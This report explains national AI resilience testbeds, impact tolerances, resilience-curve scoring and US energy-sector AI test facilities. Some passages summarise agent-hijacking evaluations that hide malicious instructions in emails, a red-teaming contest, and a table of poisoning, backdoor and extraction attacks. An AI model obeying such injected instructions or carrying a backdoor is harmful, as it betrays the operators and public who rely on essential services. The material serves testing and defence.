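# National AI resilience testbeds: purpose, design and precedents in other sectors

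## What an AI resilience testbed is and what it would test

A national AI resilience testbed is a government-run or government-backed facility or programme that tests whether essential services keep working when artificial intelligence (AI) fails, is attacked, becomes unavailable or is used by an attacker. The idea borrows heavily from finance, energy and cybersecurity, where regulators and companies were rehearsing failures and break-ins long before AI became a concern.

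Suppose a power utility uses an AI assistant in its control room to sort incoming alarms by urgency and suggest which lines to switch. A storm brings down a dozen lines in an hour, and the assistant starts ranking the alarms wrongly, or stops responding because the company that hosts it has its own outage. A government would want to know in advance how long the operators would take to notice the wrong rankings, whether they could run the network by hand, and whether any of them has done so recently. It would also want to know whether the neighbouring utility, the phone network and the ambulance dispatchers depend on the same model, and who decides the order if the supplier can reconnect only a few customers at first. Testing the model alone would not answer these questions.

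### Resilience and testbed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and other harms from general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Resisting makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens, absorbing keeps critical functions going during it, recovering restores normal function, and adapting changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. The utility resists by checking the assistant before installing it, absorbs by changing to manual switching, and recovers when its operators again have a working assistant that they trust. It adapts if it then rewrites the supplier's contract or drills its staff more often. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories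 overlap. A regular manual drill, for example, belongs under at least two of them.

Testing more than one sector at a time can reveal problems that a test of a single sector would miss. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work.

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, offers a serviceable legal definition of a testbed: a facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise, equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies. Senator Todd Young and three co-sponsors introduced the bill in February 2026, and it would also set up a federal programme to support AI testbeds. The definition covers simulations and recurring tests as well as buildings, but it is limited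 to testing tools. A resilience testbed has to test the whole service around the tool, including its staff, backups and suppliers. That makes "transparent" and "replicable" testing harder to achieve, because a control-room crew never handles the same storm twice in the same way, and a public list of ways to stop a water company would mostly help attackers.

### The four things it could test

The most obvious thing to test is an AI system inside an essential service. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed an early and limited version: a US testbed for the AI models that the government buys to serve citizens. In the energy sector, the US Department of Energy has the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where users can attack a model and measure how easily the attacks succeed. A resilience test would also test the limits that operators put around the model. *Winning the AI Pentathlon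 Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools rather than only answering questions) that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part when it should enter one. A cap on orders per hour would contain the mistake. It would take a test to find out whether the same cap would block genuine orders in the week after a storm, when a utility needs thousands of parts.

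Attackers can also use AI against a service that contains none, such as a water company with old pump controllers. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that new AI models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000% (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Defenders have these models too. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos to send prioritised warnings and fixes to government and private defenders (S&P Global, 2026). A test could measure how many days the water company takes to install a fix after a warning arrives, and whether it can do so without stopping the pumps.

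A testbed would also test the sudden loss of the AI or its supplier, which may have nothing to do with the customer. Jackson describes a shared data centre in which one tenant's AI system starts to cause harm. The design of such centres makes it difficult to identify the system responsible, so the operator may have to shut down the whole site or cut its connections. A hospital whose scheduling assistant runs in the same building would lose it as well. Jackson advises infrastructure operators to preserve fallbacks, such as manual operation or older systems, but concedes that maintaining them alongside the automation costs money. Staff can also lose the skills that fallbacks depend on. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project description, lists workforce deskilling among the risks that can build up slowly and stay hidden until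 a disruption. A written plan for manual operation is therefore weak evidence that staff can still carry it out, and removing the AI for a shift, under safe conditions, would be a better test.

Last, a testbed would test the people and institutions that have to respond. In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms ran their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants told reporters such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Jackson expects the same difficulty for local emergency managers. A power cut caused by AI might look just like one caused by a thunderstorm, but fixing it would require different work and calls to different people.

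Several related terms are narrower than "resilience testbed". A model evaluation systematically assesses what an AI model or system can do, how vulnerable it is or what effects it may have, and developers often run one before release. A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks for comparing systems. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try out a new product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed, and both sides mainly learn how the rules should apply. A resilience testbed could use any of these, but its result would show whether a service kept running and for how many people, for example how many homes still had power.

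### Why safeguards on the model are not enough

AI developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that argues for preparing society as well, gives three reasons why these measures don't prevent all harm. Training a capable model keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it, and some of them will skip the safeguards. Users can remove or get around the safeguards that exist. And many dangerous abilities are also useful. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws, for example, so it is hard to block one group without blocking the other.

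Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. If that holds, a lab that restricts access to a dangerous ability delays its spread by about a year at most. The 2025 Singapore Consensus had three pillars: risk assessment, safe development and control after deployment. Its contributors added societal resilience as a fourth in the 2026 edition because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient.

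Testing before release also reveals only part of what a model will be able to do, because a developer cannot anticipate everything that others will later build with it. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can improve a model's abilities after training by spending more computing power on each answer, building software around the model, or combining it with data that the developer never had. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes.

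The other half of the case concerns shared dependence, which Goemans and colleagues call monoculture. If one or a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in one of them appears everywhere that model is used at once. A deliberate attack could have a similar reach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that an attacker might take AI systems offline or, worse, leave them apparently working while malicious code spreads, and that no single company can defend against this alone. Jessica Maksimov, co-author of the group's report, warned in remarks published by Justice when the report launched that an attack could incapacitate health care, finance and manufacturing together. The CrowdStrike outage is a precedent that did not involve AI. One security company's error spread through its customers and caused widespread disruption.

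Jackson builds a broader argument on this, starting from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to keep happening. A country's gain from AI is then its benefits minus the cost of accidents, added up over many years. A country that gets advanced AI late but handles accidents better could end up ahead of a country that got it first. Jackson illustrates this with notional curves in which the latecomer comes out ahead even though its accident costs are only 5% lower.

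How much this proves depends on the size of the costs. In an invented example, AI brings the pioneer benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost it 90, so it nets 10. A rival that starts three years later, with costs 5% lower, nets 14.5 a year and overtakes in the tenth year. If accidents cost the pioneer 50, a rival with the same 5% advantage takes 63 years to overtake. Jackson does say that resilience matters more as AI risk grows more severe. But the 5% is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a given drill, fallback or limit on an agent saves. A testbed could measure some of those savings.

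### The case for working on the model instead

Goemans and colleagues set out a reasonable argument against their own position. Many of the impressive systems built around models ran on frontier or near-frontier models, so intervening on the model still matters most, and spreading effort over many other measures could waste it. The Singapore Consensus reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers had not adopted them, which lends this argument some support. Resilience work can also backfire. Bengio and colleagues note in the Safety Report that tools for finding software flaws may help attackers as well as defenders.

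Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to complement work on the model. They add that as widely available AI improves, more people can do dangerous things with it, even if access to the best models stays restricted. The essay on adaptation compares the two approaches to climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and build flood defences.

"Do both" is a fair reply, but it does not settle how to divide a limited budget. The right division probably differs among the four objects. Training a model to refuse bad requests does nothing for a hospital whose supplier has gone offline, or for an emergency manager who does not know whom to call. The two approaches do compete over misuse. A better safeguard at a few AI companies might protect everyone at once, while hardening thousands of water companies is slow. Choosing between them would take evidence about how well the hardening works.

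### What governments know so far

There is very little of that evidence. The Safety Report calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as protocols for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. The report's own examples of resilience measures come from precedents that did not involve AI. One reason for the shortage is that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single company has much incentive to pay for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects on protecting societal systems, up to £4 million in all. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

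A testbed's staff would also need to know what to test first. RAND Europe is working with the same institute on a way to monitor AI's effect on the resilience of British infrastructure, because no widely adopted method exists. Its framework separates three dimensions of fragility: how far a sector is exposed to AI, where the fragility comes from (dependence on one vendor, for example), and how mature the measures for limiting damage are. RAND Europe is drawing on detailed evidence from energy and water, with additional analysis of food and telecoms, and checking the framework in workshops with operators and regulators. Separating the dimensions is useful because a water company that uses a lot of AI but can run without it is in a better position than one that uses a little and can't.

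*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) groups country-level indicators under three headings. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely, coping capacity covers the resources for responding in the immediate aftermath, and adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce risk over the longer term. The paper gives worked examples for two kinds of risk.

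| | Cyber risks | Chemical and biological risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of cyberattacks | Population health and density; baseline healthcare capacity; presence of extremist groups; availability of weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of cybersecurity professionals; adoption of software patches | Emergency response plans; specialist training for responders; stockpiles of medicines and vaccines |
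| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; infrastructure protection; AI literacy | Long-term preparedness planning; screening of orders for synthetic DNA; threat sharing |

General indicators of vulnerability, such as income per head and the state's ability to raise taxes, apply to both columns. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data, they identified some weak spots, including medical stockpiles and gaps in the cybersecurity workforce. They did not attempt an overall score, and they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because there was no agreed standard to compare it with. Much of the data came from international rankings, so it showed mainly how Australia compared with other countries. The framework can show how many cybersecurity professionals a country has, but finding out how they would perform on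 the night of the storm requires a test.

### Whether such a facility exists

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to run a cross-sector facility that tests whether essential services keep working when AI systems fail, attackers use AI, or AI suppliers become unavailable, though a classified one may exist.

The closest existing programmes are American, and none is an AI resilience testbed. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a testbed called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. It spans several fields, but its purpose is to compare the performance of companies' models on hidden data (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST also has a centre with the nonprofit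 MITRE that covers power grids, telecoms, water treatment, finance and healthcare, which is the right range of sectors. However, the centre has two years to speed up the development and adoption of AI agents that detect and repair cyberthreats, so it builds defences and does not test whether the services survive. Of the other two programmes, Mjölnir covers only the energy sector and Gold Eagle distributes information.

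Other proposals have a similar emphasis. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) calls for the US government to extend the AI-driven defences of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative with other companies, to energy, water, transport and healthcare. In Britain, RAND Europe's project comes closest to the subject because it covers several sectors and looks at recovery as well as attack, but it will produce a monitoring framework and a set of indicators rather than a testbed.

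## How a resilience test is designed and scored

Before a utility switches off its AI assistant as a test, it has to decide which service it is testing, how much disruption it could accept and how it will measure the result. British financial regulators have written most of a procedure for making these decisions. They wrote it for banks and insurers, but a power company or a hospital could use it with few changes.

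### Choosing a service and its tolerance

The first step is to choose one service that people outside the organisation use. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), which sets out what the supervisor expects of British banks and insurers, doesn't count internal functions such as payroll as services in themselves, but includes them when a service cannot run without them. For example, if a bank's risk department has to clear each trade, the bank tests that clearance as part of executing trades. By the same reasoning, the utility with the alarm assistant would test the supply of electricity, including the assistant's part in it. The utility would then list everything the supply depends on, including the model, the company that hosts it, the alarm data and the operators who could manage without the model.

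The organisation next sets an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption to the service that it judges bearable. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires every tolerance to include a length of time. Firms should add a second measure where it helps, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity. The utility might decide that supply should not stay below 70% of normal for more than 2 hours. To set the time limit, a firm can assume an outage of some length, ask what harm would follow, and lengthen the outage until the harm becomes unacceptable. The tolerance must also hold at the busiest times, so the utility should consider the harm an outage would cause on a January evening.

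Firms set the tolerance by assuming that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability. This suits AI, because nobody has the data to estimate how often an alarm assistant will fail in a storm. But a tolerance covers only one disruption at a time. A service that failed for an hour and fifty minutes every week would stay within a two-hour limit all year. If Jackson is right that AI agents will cause a steady run of accidents, a testbed would also need a limit on total disruption over a year.

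British firms had to set their tolerances by 31 March 2022 and had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within them. Some firms need two tolerances for the same service, because the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of firms while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets. A company that holds securities for investors might find that six hours of disruption harms its clients and eight hours threatens the company itself. It can then satisfy both regulators by building its systems to meet the six-hour limit.

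Boards approve the tolerances and also use them to decide where to invest. Under rules taking effect in March 2027, regulators expect firms to report an incident before it breaches a tolerance, according to the law firm TLT in *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms*. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the whole financial system, has set its own tolerance for critical payments, which firms must be able to make on the intended date even during a severe disruption. The committee also sponsors a stress test of how operational failures would spread.

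Three US bank regulators revised their guidance on models in April. According to the OCC's bulletin on it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also not enforceable.

### The scenario and the baseline

A tolerance has to be tested against a scenario, and British regulators ask for one that is severe but plausible. Firms can base it on past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors, and make it more severe by removing more resources or removing one for longer. The FCA's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022), a section of its rulebook, tells firms to consider disruptions such as corrupted data, absent key staff and the loss of a supplier's service. Most of these have an AI equivalent. An AI assistant that ranks alarms wrongly does much the same damage as corrupted data, and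 an outage at the assistant's host amounts to losing a supplier. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), a review published a year after the deadline, treats the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as plausible scenarios that firms should be testing.

The scenario begins after prevention has failed, since the aim is to test recovery. Firms should also run some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, so that managers and supervisors learn what would cause that. But the Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that a firm may be unable to cope if power, transport or telecoms are unavailable. That exception is reasonable for a single bank, but a national testbed could not make it, because failures that cross sectors are much of the reason for building one.

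The baseline is the same service in the same scenario without the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that the utility keeps 85% of its customers supplied through a storm when the assistant works, 60% when it fails, and 75% when the operators have never had an assistant. The assistant adds 10 points when it works and subtracts 15 when it fails, so the utility is better off with it as long as it fails in fewer than 40% of storms. A test that compared only the working and failing assistant would show a 25-point drop, which might lead the utility to discard a useful tool.

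This baseline will be harder to reproduce after a few years of deskilling. The utility could run the baseline test twice, once with staff who practise manual switching and once with an ordinary shift. The difference would show how much skill the ordinary shift had lost.

Researchers who test AI agents often use a different baseline. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the agents' tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and divided each agent's success rate under these faults by its success rate without them. This ratio measures how well an agent copes with broken tools, but not whether a service would do better without the agent, because every run included one. Most models scored close to 1, the best possible score. They had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning,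 so a control-room scenario should include operators who phrase the same request differently.

### The resilience curve

The main thing to measure is how much of the service people receive from one hour to the next. Plotted against time, the service level forms a resilience curve. The line runs flat at 100%, drops when the shock arrives, perhaps stays low for a while, and climbs back. Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced the measure that goes with it in earthquake engineering, in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003). They defined the loss of resilience as the area between full service and actual service:

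Loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is the service level in percent at time t, t₀ is the moment of the shock and t₁ is the moment of full recovery. Dividing the result by 100 converts it to hours of full service lost, so a result of 3 hours equals the loss from a complete outage lasting 3 hours.

Suppose service A falls to 60% of its normal level, stays there for 4 hours and then recovers evenly over 8. It loses 40% of its service for the first 4 hours, which equals 1.6 hours of full service. During the recovery it loses an average of 20% for 8 hours, which is another 1.6, for a total of 3.2 hours. Service B falls to 80%, stays there for 2 hours and recovers evenly over 10, so it loses 0.4 plus 1.0, or 1.4 hours. Both take 12 hours to recover, so they would score the same on recovery time alone.

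If the tolerance is no more than 2 hours below 70%, A fails because it spends 4 hours at 60% and then, regaining 5 points an hour, takes another 2 hours to reach 70%. B passes because it never falls below 70%. A third service, C, shows that the loss and the tolerance can give different results.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest service level | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Hours at the lowest level | 4 | 2 | 20 |
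| Hours of even recovery | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Loss, in hours of full service | 3.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Hours below 70% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Passes |

C loses more service than A but still passes, because a quarter of its service is missing for most of a day without crossing the line. Whether it should pass depends on the service. A water company might get through such a shortfall by asking people to skip baths, but an ambulance service could not. The area has the opposite weakness, since it treats one hour of complete blackout as equal to ten hours at 90% service. A testbed should therefore report both the area and whether service crossed the line.

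If the vertical axis shows the number of customers served, a hospital counts the same as a holiday cottage. The axis should also include only correct service. The Prudential Regulation Authority holds that a service which keeps running with unreliable data is not within its tolerance, and that carrying on can sometimes do more harm than stopping. If operators shut the assistant down because they no longer trusted it, the testers should not mark the shutdown itself as a failure.

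The testers have to record when the operators noticed the problem, who made each decision and how long it took, because the curve does not show what caused its shape. Service A's 4 hours at the bottom might consist of three and a half hours before anyone noticed a problem and half an hour of manual switching, or the reverse, and the two cases need different repairs. Kathy Hsu, of the security company AttackIQ, gives an example in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* A security team detects an intruder using a stolen account, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling it. AttackIQ has a commercial interest in more testing, but the example is fair.

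### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Testers should write down the pass mark before the first run, because a looser definition of success is tempting after a disappointing result. Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects the responders to contain the attack.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) is a good model for designing and scoring a resilience test. The researchers re-ran the work of coding agents under tighter restrictions to see whether any of it would lose its verdict. They had registered in advance that they needed at least 200 usable results and would conclude the restrictions mattered only if at least 3% of verdicts were lost, with a lower statistical bound above 1%. They got 281 usable results and no lost verdicts, so they dropped their hypothesis as planned, but warned that the result gave no assurance of safety.

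One reason for the warning was that 31 of the 312 results drawn could not be scored. In one group, the upper limit on the rate of lost verdicts was 4.95%, but it rose to 27.17% when the group's 13 unusable results were counted as losses. A testbed will have the same problem whenever a simulator crashes halfway through a storm, so its operators should decide beforehand whether to count the run as a failure, repeat it or leave it out.

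### Why AI needs repeated runs

An AI agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the setting that adds randomness, but results still varied for reasons such as hardware rounding and server load. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

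In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all of them do pass^k. An essential service needs a high pass^k. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting through each storm has only a 59% chance of getting through five in a row. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many published scores still rest on a single run, which cannot show the difference between the two measures.

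The number of runs also limits what a clean record can prove. If an assistant fails each run independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs with no failures, the bound is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 2,995.

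A bound of 1% may not be good enough, since an assistant that handles 2,000 bursts of alarms a year could fail 20 times and still be within it. A test with no failures also provides less evidence when the failure rates being compared are lower. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean trials are about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. They are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is almost no evidence. Kaur recommends working out which claims a test could support before running it.

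The upper limit on the failure rate depends on whether the results are independent. Replaying one storm 300 times mostly shows how the assistant handles that storm. In the group of coding results with no lost verdicts, the upper limit was 4.95% if every result counted as independent. But the results came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks were independent, the limit on the share of tasks affected was 11.29%. The testers also have to be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero.

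No control-room crew can rehearse 300 storms. Five rehearsals without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, so on their own they are very weak evidence that the service will hold. A sensible design splits the work between laboratory tests and a few full rehearsals. Laboratory tests can run the assistant thousands of times, find the limits at which it fails and check whether the results transfer to other configurations. The testers can then show a crew its typical and worst behaviour in the full rehearsals.

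### Where the bound stops holding

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker works to make sure they do not. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, demonstrated this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Its staff tested agents built on a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude by hiding malicious instructions in data that the agents read, such as emails. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that the testers designed for this model worked 81% of the time. A test that used only existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

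Attackers can also keep trying. On five selected tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Even if a system's true failure rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded against each of 13 frontier models. For deliberate attacks, a testbed would do better to report what skilled attackers achieved with a stated amount of time and access than to report a failure rate.

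The bound also stops holding when the model is updated, because the 300 clean runs tested only the earlier version. The customer may not know that the version has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to stay on one version. DeepSeek kept the same model name in service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Suppliers can also change the instructions, safety filters or routing around a model without changing its name or version.

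### Repairing and testing again

After a test, the utility repairs the weaknesses it found and runs the same test again. Hsu notes that closing a repair ticket shows only that someone did the work, and the FCA's rulebook requires firms to repeat a test after improving something in response to it. A crew that faces the same storm twice will do better partly because it remembers the storm, so the utility should follow the repeat with a new scenario of similar severity. Some weaknesses persist for years despite this process. According to the FCA's 2026 review, many firms would still find it hard to stay within tolerance during a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier.

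FCA rules also require a new test when the firm's business, important services or tolerances change materially, and otherwise at regular intervals. A supplier's model update does not obviously count as a material change to the firm's business. The Prudential Regulation Authority's wording covers such updates more clearly because it ties testing to changes in the resources behind a service, which include models. The Authority also expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told firms in May 2026 to plan for more frequent testing because frontier AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster.

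Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing a change or evaluating a system again: a change in its capabilities, a drift in its behaviour and a change to one of its components. Applied to the utility, and with a regular date added, they suggest something like this:

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier alters instructions, filters or routing around the model | A fixed set of recorded storms, many runs each |
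| The supplier replaces the model | All the repeated runs, then one full rehearsal with a crew |
| The assistant gains a new power, such as switching lines itself | The whole design, starting from the tolerance |
| The utility's own checks show different behaviour, with no notice from the supplier | The recorded storms first, and the rest if the difference is real |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | A full rehearsal at least once a year |

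The fourth row depends on the utility running its own checks. It could give the assistant 60 cases a day, drawn at random from past storms. If the failure rate had jumped to 5%, the check would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure on the first day. But an assistant with a normal failure rate of 1% would also fail at least once on nearly half of all days, so the utility would have to judge several days' results together.

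Fixing on one version reduces unexpected changes but does not eliminate them. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, and customers should treat the move to a new one as a major release of their own software. The utility can write notice periods into its contract. It should also get written permission to run the tests, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage outside evaluation. They also found that none of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in the company's safety documents. Until companies publish more, a customer has to rely mostly on the supplier's word and its own daily checks to tell whether the model has changed.

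## Laboratory tests of AI models and agents meant for infrastructure

A utility needs a laboratory to test its alarm assistant on the same storm hundreds of times. The US Department of Energy has two testbeds for such tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Mjölnir, which opened in April 2026, measures how well a model withstands attack. Stormbreaker followed in July and measures how an AI system's performance changes with its instructions, tools and surroundings.

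Both support the Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS) programme. The Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) launched it in 2024, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists three aims for the programme: defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, using AI in that defence, and protecting the AI that energy companies run. These aims overlap because an AI tool that guards a network can itself be attacked. Sage Briscoe, who heads AI-FORTS, says organisations have to check whether new software would give attackers another way in.

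The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27 million for technology development. The money would fund AI-FORTS, further work on AI testbeds, and research on wildfires, winter storms and shootings at substations. The proposal would cut CESER's total budget from $190 million to about $160 million.

### Mjölnir: attacks on a model

Mjölnir's users upload a model meant for energy operations, planning or grid management and run attacks on it. The tests estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or a break-in. The Department of Energy says users can see which model is most robust and by what margin.

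The department mentions two goals an attacker might have, manipulating a model's behaviour and extracting private information, but does not list the methods Mjölnir uses. NIST (2025) catalogues attacks on AI models, which gives an idea of what a full set of tests would cover. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Effect on the alarm assistant |
|---|---|---|
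| Evasion | Alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it | A serious alarm looks minor |
| Availability poisoning | Corrupts the training data so that the model gets worse at everything | Rankings are poor on every shift |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts the training data so that the model gets certain cases wrong | Alarms from one substation always rank low |
| Backdoor poisoning | Trains the model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears | Any alarm containing a certain code drops to the bottom |
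| Data reconstruction | Recovers training data from the model | Details of the network leak |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a certain record was in the training data | An outsider learns which sites supplied records |
| Model extraction | Copies the model by studying its answers | The attacker can practise on the copy |

Ordinary tests are bad at finding some security flaws, such as backdoors. A model with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, so it could pass a thousand storm simulations and still be compromised.

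The difference between two models' test scores can also be misleading. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of altered inputs in a large set that the model gets wrong. *Lantern*, an account of an interactive tool for attacking image-recognition models, argues that a real attacker would not usually attack in bulk. Someone with a copy of the model can try hundreds of inputs in private and use only the one that works. In 200 independent tries, an attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once, whether each try has a 2% or a 4% chance of working. A model with half the attack success rate might therefore give a utility hardly any more protection.

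A utility also can't upload a model it doesn't have. If a supplier hosts the alarm assistant, the supplier would have to upload it, and the upload might not include the instructions and filters that the supplier puts around the model.

### Stormbreaker: changing what surrounds the model

The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists six things that affect how a large language model (LLM) or an agent built on one performs: the model itself, its standing instructions, users' requests, written guidance for particular tasks, the tools it can use, and the environment it works in. A conventional benchmark changes only the model. This allows a fair comparison between models, but every utility will have its own instructions, tools and network, so the benchmark's ranking may not hold there.

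Stormbreaker's users can change one or more of these components and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. The department calls this configuration transfer. They can test either an assistant that helps defend the grid or an AI agent that an attacker might use.

Changing a model's tools can greatly change its score. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 cybersecurity tasks set in simulated digital substations, with and without a set of specialised tools. On tasks that involved a live system, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 solved 25.5% without the tools, the lowest score of the five, and 82.4% with them. GPT-5 mini went from 48.3% to 76.6%, so its 23-point lead over Qwen3.5 became a 6-point deficit. There were only 21 live tasks, so the 6-point gap could be chance, but the loss of a 23-point lead is harder to explain that way. Qwen3.5's score on analysing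 recorded network traffic fell slightly with the tools, from 90.0% to 86.7%.

### What 1,440 runs would show

Suppose the utility is choosing between models A, B and C for its alarm assistant. It writes three sets of instructions: a brief one, a checklist, and one that tells the assistant to warn the operator when readings conflict. It tries each model with the alarm log alone and with the log plus a live map of the network. It tests each combination in four environments: a calm day, a storm, a storm with missing sensor readings, and a storm in which an intruder feeds in false readings. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 configurations, or 1,440 runs at 20 runs each. The invented results below show how often the assistant ranked the alarms correctly. Each figure combines the three sets of instructions, so it is based on 60 runs.

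| | A, log only | A, log and map | B, log only | B, log and map | C, log only | C, log and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Storm | 85% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 60% | 90% |
| Storm, missing readings | 70% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 45% | 85% |
| Storm, false readings | 50% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 40% | 75% |

A benchmark that used one storm and the log alone would rank A first, B second and C third. The utility would buy A and probably connect it to the map as well, expecting the extra information to help. The map does help or makes no difference in most conditions, but when an intruder feeds in false readings, A relies on the map and gets the ranking right only 20% of the time. C does best in that storm, at 75%, if it has the map.

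But a utility whose map often goes down in bad weather should probably buy B, even though B does not come first on the benchmark or in the comparison with the map. If the map fails during an ordinary storm, C drops from 90% to 60%, while B drops only from 85% to 80%.

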